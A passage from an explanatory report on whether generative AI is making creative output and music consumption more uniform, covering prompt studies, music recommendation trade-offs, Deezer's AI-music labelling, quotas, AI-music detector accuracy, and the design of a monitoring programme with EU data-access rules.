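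The theory about raters probably doesn't explain all the similarity, since Fortier and colleagues found that most of it appears before models learn from preferences. Asking for probabilities may also be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a full list worked about as well or better. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities.

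*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) clarifies why lists help. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for one coin flip at a time, it returned the same side about 95% of the time, but when they asked for two flips in one list, heads and tails came out even. The model can write a balanced list, but it doesn't pick at random across separate requests.

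Lists of AI outputs can add only limited variety to a whole culture. If a million people receive the same five jokes and each picks the funniest, many will still tell the same one. Doshi and Hauser's experiment with short stories gives some reason to worry, because writers given five AI ideas produced stories almost as similar to one another as writers given one idea did.

*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, with 81 design problems such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. Many of the prompts led the model through a method that human designers use to get past their first ideas. Others simply told the model to go beyond obvious answers and include wild or playful ones.

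The simple prompts generally did at least as well as the elaborate methods. Individual ideas became less similar to the same model's other ideas for the same problem. But ideas from different models remained similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology. The test included no human answers to the same problems and no human ratings, so it can't show whether a group of designers would have produced more varied ideas.

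They also tried adding adjectives to the problems. Surprising adjectives moved ideas farther from the usual ones but closer to one another. Parikh's one-word tests also suggest that asking for something unusual can produce similar answers, since requests for an unusual fruit mostly produced durian and rambutan.

Asking a model for variety can also be unhelpful when a user wants one correct answer. Liu Xia reports that researchers at Meta and MIT have the model identify the type of task and then choose a suitable prompt. For an algebra problem, the model might show several methods that all reach the same solution.

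### What creators can do

Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became clearly more alike when AI suggested them, but not when AI only helped people explain their own metaphors. This is the best evidence for settling on an idea before consulting AI, though the experiment changed the kind of help people got, not just its timing. A direct test would give everyone the same suggestions, but show them to some people before they had an idea of their own and to others after.

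Weaker writers also lose more by thinking first, since they have the most to gain from AI's ideas. Everyone's wording would still become more alike if they all let the same model polish it.

Giving different people different chatbots looks less promising, at least for text, because Wenger and Kenett found that models from different companies are almost as similar as versions of the same model. Better prompts may not make the models much more different. In the test by Schaeffer and colleagues, the poet prompt raised the effective rank of the differences between models by only 26%. Music generators may be an exception, since they seem to be less alike.

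Having different people use different prompts seems more promising. Liu Xia reports that scientists advise users to describe their cultural background or writing style to the model. That would at least stop strangers from sending identical requests. But Dong and Yakura's simulated writers were less varied than real people, even though each had a different biography. A writer who describes the smell of their grandmother's kitchen gives the model much more to work with than an age and an education, so the advice may well be good. It still needs a trial with real writers.

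### Ranking less familiar music

Streaming services can reorder the songs they recommend. Hansen (2021), in *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading*, reports a study with Spotify researchers that measured how much this lowers listener satisfaction. The study used two months of listening by a million people and counted a song as satisfying if the listener didn't skip it.

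The more advanced recommenders in the study chose songs that people skipped less often but were 4–5% more popular than those chosen by a simple recommender that matched songs to past taste. On Netflix, by contrast, improvements to the recommender spread viewing more widely. So better predictions don't necessarily help less popular artists.

The researchers then tried four ways to promote less popular songs. The table compares each with a recommender trained only to avoid skips. The settings were chosen for this report to make the falls in popularity as similar as possible.

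| Method | How it works | Fall in average popularity | Fall in share of songs not skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Trains the recommender with a bonus for less popular songs that listeners don't skip | 16.1% | 1.5% |
| Interpolation | Adds a bonus for low popularity to each song's relevance score | 14.8% | 1.8% |
| Interleaving | Sometimes takes the next song from a list that puts the least popular first | 14.8% | 2.5% |
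| Submodular selection | Builds a set of relevant songs that differ in popularity, so that each similar addition counts for less | 10.5% | 2.7% |

Reward shaping reduced listener satisfaction the least. Like DARLING, it multiplies variety by quality, so a less popular song gets no extra reward if the listener skips it. Interpolation reduced satisfaction slightly more but is much easier to build and adjust. Interleaving reduced it further, probably because it adds unfamiliar songs regardless of whether the listener is likely to enjoy them.

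A loss of 1.5% offline may be more serious than it looks. Hansen notes that gains of 2–3% on such offline measures led to gains of more than 10–15% in important measures of satisfaction in live tests. If losses are magnified in the same way, satisfaction would fall enough for a service to notice.

The study replayed old listening sessions instead of trying the new rankings on real people. It assumed that someone would react to a song the same way wherever it appeared, and it could recommend only songs the person had originally been offered. It therefore can't show whether people tire of unfamiliar music or come to like it.

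A song's popularity had no correlation with skipping, but people were more likely to skip songs that differed from their past listening. A service can therefore probably promote little-known artists who suit a listener's taste with fewer skips than if it promoted unfamiliar kinds of music. That would help the artists and might spread plays more evenly across the audience. It would do little to widen the range of music each person hears, because a techno fan would still be hearing techno, only by lesser-known artists.

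### Labelling and hiding AI music

Deezer detects fully AI-generated tracks, labels them, and keeps them out of algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the company excluded more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026 Deezer announced a switch, due before the end of the year, that will let listeners also remove AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results.

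The labels identify AI-generated music, which most listeners can't recognize by ear. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. The switch lets listeners choose whether to hear AI music, and 45% of streaming users in the same survey wanted to filter out songs that were fully AI-generated.

Deezer has published no test of whether these measures keep listening varied. AI tracks get only a tiny share of plays, so hiding them can't change much yet. The policy may matter more as a precaution, since it stops generated songs from spreading through recommendations if they become more appealing. But it covers only fully generated music, so songs by a hundred singers who all took their lyrics from the same chatbot would get no label. It would also remove an unusual, original piece from recommendations if someone made it entirely with a generator.

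Deezer's detector could also hide human musicians' work by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand human tracks, it would hide close to 90 of the nearly 90,000 that can arrive in a day.

### Quotas and discoverability rules

To protect local music, France has required private radio stations since the 1990s to play a minimum share of French-language songs, typically around 40%. Some stations met the quota by repeating a few French hits, so it raised the share of French songs without ensuring that listeners heard a wide range of them. Since 2016, if ten songs make up more than half of a station's French-language plays, the plays above half don't count toward the quota.

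Evidence that quotas change what people choose to hear is limited. The economists Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel studied decades of pop charts from many countries and found that people had increasingly favoured music from their own country. They suggested that radio quotas might explain part of the change. But a country with a strong music industry is more likely to demand a quota, so it is hard to tell how much the quota achieved.

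Newer laws address discoverability, or how easily people come across a work on a platform. Canada's Online Streaming Act, passed in 2023, lets the broadcasting regulator set requirements for showcasing Canadian content but bars it from requiring a specific algorithm. Quebec's law, introduced as Bill 109 in 2025, lets the provincial government set requirements for how much French-language content platforms offer and how easy that content is to find.

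These rules probably influence listening less than a radio quota does, because streaming subscribers can scroll past a shelf of French songs every day, while people who leave the radio on will hear them. A service could test such a shelf by showing it to randomly chosen subscribers and measuring how much French-language music they play across the whole app, not just from the shelf. It would also need to count how many different artists they play, or it could repeat the mistake of the early French quota. Generators can now produce French songs in any quantity, so a quota based only on language could be filled with songs that all sound alike.

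## How to design a system that detects convergence

A government that sets a music quota, or a developer who retrains a chatbot, needs to know whether variety recovered afterwards. Nobody can combine the existing studies into a trend that would show this, because each used its own sample, metric and baseline. A monitoring programme would measure the same things in the same way every year.

The designers of a system that detects convergence would first have to decide which differences matter. Rios-Sialer argues that the people affected should help choose them. In one of Rios-Sialer's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, who was usually a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when a story began with "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse female. A monitor that tracked only vocabulary or plot could rate such stories as varied.

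### What to sample, and how to weight it

The programme needs separate samples of what people make, what services show and what people consume. For music, these would be new uploads, the songs on home pages and in playlists, and plays. Each sample should be random and the same size every year, because larger samples contain more rare styles and more near-duplicates. The programme should also follow some listeners from year to year, so that the arrival of new subscribers doesn't look like a change in taste.

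An invented example shows why one sample isn't enough. Suppose two human tracks drawn at random match in style with probability 0.001. The order-2 effective number of styles is 1 divided by this probability, or 1,000. A human track and an AI track also match with probability 0.001, but two AI tracks match with probability 0.01. If AI tracks make up a share s of the total, then

match probability = 0.001 × (1 − s²) + 0.01 × s²

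| What is counted | AI share | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|
| Human music only | 0% | 1,000 |
| All uploads, equally weighted | 50% | 308 |
| All streams | 2% | 996 |
| Streams of a listener who plays only AI tracks | 100% | 100 |

In this example, music has lost more than two-thirds of its diversity when measured by uploads, but less than half a percent when measured by streams. The AI shares are close to Deezer's in 2026, but the match probabilities are made up. Both figures are correct, but a headline based on uploads would greatly exaggerate the change in what people hear.

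The stream-weighted number could fall quickly later, because the loss depends on the square of AI's share. It would be down 10% when AI reached 11% of streams, and down by half when AI reached a third. It could also barely change while a few people were strongly affected. If the 2% came from one listener in fifty playing only AI music, each of those listeners would have an effective number of 100. A simple count of styles wouldn't fall in any of these cases, because no human style has disappeared.

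### An archive and a verified human group

The programme also needs a fixed archive of works from before 2022, because very little work published then involved generative AI. The archive should cover at least ten years, because hit songs and academic prose were already changing before chatbots, and a single year can't show a trend. Where possible, it should come from library deposits or copies saved at the time, because many obscure works are probably no longer online.

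An archive can't show what people would make now without AI, so the programme also needs a current group of people working without it. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose pilot probably collected mostly AI-written answers, recommend using attention checks and verifying where each answer came from. Writers could work in a supervised room without phones, and musicians could submit dated drafts and recording files.

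The human comparison group should answer the same requests as the models, at a similar length and with the same number of answers per request. People also give identical answers to some requests. Many would finish the phrase "as busy as a" with "bee", so two chatbots that both do so haven't shown unusual convergence. The group should also include people from many countries, or human answers will look more alike than they are.

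### A validated and stable instrument

No measure of similarity in meaning has yet passed the test that Schaeffer and colleagues propose. People would judge how similar the answers in matched sets are, and researchers would check which automatic measures agree with those judgments. The candidates include cosine similarity with different cut-offs, ratings by language models, overlap in wording, and the effective number of categories that human readers assign. The test should use open-ended requests from real users, current embedding models, and many answers per request.

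The human judgements would also determine the cut-off. Researchers who now treat a cosine similarity above 0.8 as convergence do so by convention. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work showing that a few of the numbers in an embedding can dominate the similarity score, and that rescaling the numbers brings the score closer to human judgement. A music monitor would need the same test, comparing its scores with listeners' judgements of recordings.

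Averages are also too crude. An average similarity of 0.8 could come from one dominant idea plus a few very different ones, or from slight variations on a single idea. Schaeffer and colleagues call for summaries sensitive to rare answers. A monitor could report the share of work in the most common style and how many of the archive's rare styles still appear in new work. It should report several metrics for within-person diversity, between-person difference and pooled diversity.

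The embedding model must stay the same, or a change in the instrument could look like a change in culture. The programme should keep its own copy, because a company can alter or withdraw a model it offers online. Researchers can rescore the archive each year. Its contents never change, so any change in its score must come from the instrument.

However, a frozen model gets out of date. Its training data doesn't include genres that emerged later, so it might place several of them close together, which would look like convergence. The programme should therefore run a newer model alongside the old one for a few years before switching, much as a weather station does when it replaces a thermometer.

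The archive also provides a null distribution. Researchers can draw many pairs of random samples from the same year to see how much a score varies by chance, then compare successive years to see how much it normally changes. Suppose pooled diversity rose or fell by up to 4% a year before 2022, with no lasting trend. A 3% fall in one year would be within the normal range, but five such falls in a row would reduce diversity by about 14%, which would be hard to explain as normal variation.

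### Groups without the AI feature

Even a clear fall in diversity wouldn't show that AI caused it. A service that introduces AI-written playlists, or a writing app that introduces suggestions, can test whether the feature reduces diversity by withholding it from randomly chosen users. Companies already run randomized tests, but mostly for a few weeks and often to measure engagement. A monitoring system would need groups that go without the feature for a year or more.

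The groups may have to be large. If AI raised similarity by a third of a standard deviation, as in the pooled experiments with human creators, about 140 people per group would usually be enough to detect it. If the effect in everyday use were a tenth as large, each group would need about 14,000 people.

Deezer's planned switch for hiding AI music won't create comparable groups of listeners, because people who choose to hide AI music probably have different tastes from those who don't. Deezer could get a fairer comparison by inviting randomly chosen subscribers to try the switch, then comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't.

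As with recommendations, an AI feature may influence people who don't have it, and some of them may use a rival's version. A company can partly avoid this problem by introducing the feature one region at a time, in random order. Change.org's delayed launch in Australia was similar, although Australia wasn't chosen at random.

### What AI detectors can and can't do

A monitoring system can measure the diversity of all music without identifying which tracks are AI-generated. It needs an AI detector only to estimate how much AI contributes or to measure human-made music separately.

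Many audio detectors look for traces of how generators produce sound. A generator first creates a compressed version of a track, then expands it into a full recording. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method of expansion leaves small peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. These frequencies depend on the generator's design, not on its training music. One detector from Deezer's researchers averages a track's frequencies over time, subtracts the smooth background and checks the remaining peaks. Other detectors are neural networks that learn from examples to recognize patterns that distinguish AI music.

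*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on music from ten generators. The table shows the error rates of four of the detectors. The co-created tracks are human recordings that an AI generator remixed.

| Detector | AI tracks missed | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Pre-2010 human tracks wrongly flagged | AI tracks missed after pitch and speed changes | Co-created tracks missed |
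|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (neural network) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| AST (neural network) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Deezer researchers' peak method | 2.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 93.6% | 36.8% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 28.9% | 9.0% | Not tested | 42.1% | 39.6% |

ResNet18 made almost no mistakes on the ordinary test, but it wrongly flagged most human music from a different collection, uploaded before 2010, as AI-generated. It may have learned to recognise both the signs of AI and the collections its training examples came from. A detector's advertised accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on an archive.

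The peak method was much better with old human music, but it needs examples from each generator. It missed 61% of Udio tracks when trained without Udio, and 97% of tracks from Google's Lyria when trained without Lyria. The detector Deezer uses in practice may do better, since Wendel reports progress on recognising generators without specific training data.

Simple edits can also defeat the peak method, because speeding up a track moves the peaks. Dugelay and colleagues, some of whom work at Deezer, designed a detector that searches for the same pattern of peaks at different positions. After training on altered tracks, it scored 0.986 out of 1 on Suno tracks whose speed had been changed. It still did poorly on pitch-shifted tracks and needs retraining for each new generator.

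Editing can also make human music look AI-generated. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to separate AI versions of songs from remixes, slowed versions and other edits. It wrongly labelled 28% of the edited clips as AI. The test covered only 15 songs, so the rate could easily differ for other music.

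Detectors that analyze lyrics avoid some of these problems. In *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025), detectors that used transcribed lyrics scored about 90 out of 100 on pitch-shifted songs, compared with 59 for an audio detector. But lyrics-based detectors can't assess instrumentals, and they could flag a human recording because the singer used a chatbot for the lyrics.

Some AI-text detectors measure how easily a language model can predict each word, since AI text tends to be predictable. If researchers studying convergence used such a detector to remove AI text, they would also remove the most conventional human writing, and the remaining text would look more varied than human writing really is. Liang and colleagues' estimates from word frequencies avoid this problem because they don't require labelling individual texts.

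### How detection errors distort a trend

The share of tracks that a detector flags is

flagged share = true AI share × detection rate + human share × false-positive rate

If AI music accounts for 2% of plays, the peak method's error rates on AI tracks and old human music imply that nearly three-quarters of the plays it flags would be of human music. Researchers can correct for a known error rate, but a changing one can create a false trend. For example, if the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 6% because more musicians released sped-up versions of their songs, the apparent AI share would triple on a service with no AI-generated music.

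If a detector misses AI tracks, human music can seem to converge even when it hasn't changed. Suppose AI makes up half of uploads, as in the earlier example, and a new generator causes the detector to miss 60% of the AI tracks. AI tracks would then make up 37.5% of the music labelled human. The effective number of styles in that music would fall from 1,000 to about 441, so human musicians would seem to have lost more than half of their diversity.

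The programme should therefore retest its detector every year on verified human and AI tracks, including edited ones and output from new generators. The archive helps but isn't enough, because the detector's false-positive rate may be different on current human music. Partly AI-made works need their own category, since a yes-or-no label can't describe a human song with a generated drum part.

### Who can get the data

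Usage limits permitting, anyone can send a public chatbot the same requests every year and compare the answers. But only the company that runs it can see which answers people keep. Music services hold similar data about listening, and most of the large studies of their users relied on employees or research partnerships. Independent researchers can use public charts and playlists, or ask volunteers to donate their listening histories, though volunteers are unlikely to be typical listeners.

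Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to some company data. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's list of 6 November 2026 includes YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT, but not Spotify, Deezer, Apple Music, Suno or Udio. Spotify's *Information on monthly active recipients in the EU under the DSA* reported fewer than 45 million monthly users, as the law defines them, for the six months to February 2024.

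The article therefore doesn't cover the main music services or generators, but researchers could still use it to study music on YouTube and TikTok. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describes two ways to request data. Independent researchers can request data already public on the service. Researchers at recognised institutions can also apply to a national regulator for non-public data, and the regulator normally has 80 working days to act on the application.

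The second route matters more for a monitor, because public posts don't reveal what a recommender showed each person. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* describes the data researchers usually receive as only a superficial slice of public content. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

Researchers must also show that their work concerns a "systemic risk" to the EU. The law's list of these risks includes harm to freedom of expression and to public debate, but the FAQs don't mention cultural diversity. Researchers might be able to cite the risk to media pluralism instead. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law names this risk, and that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take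 readers away from news sites. A study of whether ChatGPT sends everyone to the same few publications would fit this risk better than a study of its metaphors.

ChatGPT's new obligations begin in January 2027. The Commission designated it as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether the rules also cover ordinary chats, where people write most of their stories and lyrics. Article 40 doesn't require companies to run experiments, so a monitor would still need their cooperation to withhold AI features from randomized groups.

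### What would count as an alarm

The programme should publish its criteria before the results are in, so that nobody can choose the most dramatic metric afterwards. The table gives one possible set.

| Evidence | Alarm | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| New works | Rare styles disappear for several years and few new ones replace them | New styles appear at least as fast as old ones disappear |
| Consumption | Pooled diversity, weighted by plays or readers, falls by 10% or more and beyond its usual range before 2022 | It stays within its usual range |
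| Randomized groups | People with the AI feature become more alike than those without it | The groups differ by less than a small margin set in advance |
| Measurement | Two embedding models and human judges agree | The apparent fall disappears when researchers control for length, sample or detection errors |

The strongest reason for alarm would be seeing all four signs together, because they would show a real loss of variety that reached audiences and that AI had at least partly caused. The alarm would still be warranted even if individuals had varied playlists.

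If diversity fell only in uploads, that would be a reason to check what recommenders are promoting. If diversity fell equally in the groups with and without the AI feature, the cause could be something other than AI, or the feature could have influenced both groups. Comparing regions that received the feature at different times would help distinguish between these explanations.

Finding no difference is reassuring only if the study could have detected one. If the estimated effect on pooled diversity is a 3% fall, with a plausible range from a 15% fall to a 9% rise, the programme should report the result as inconclusive.
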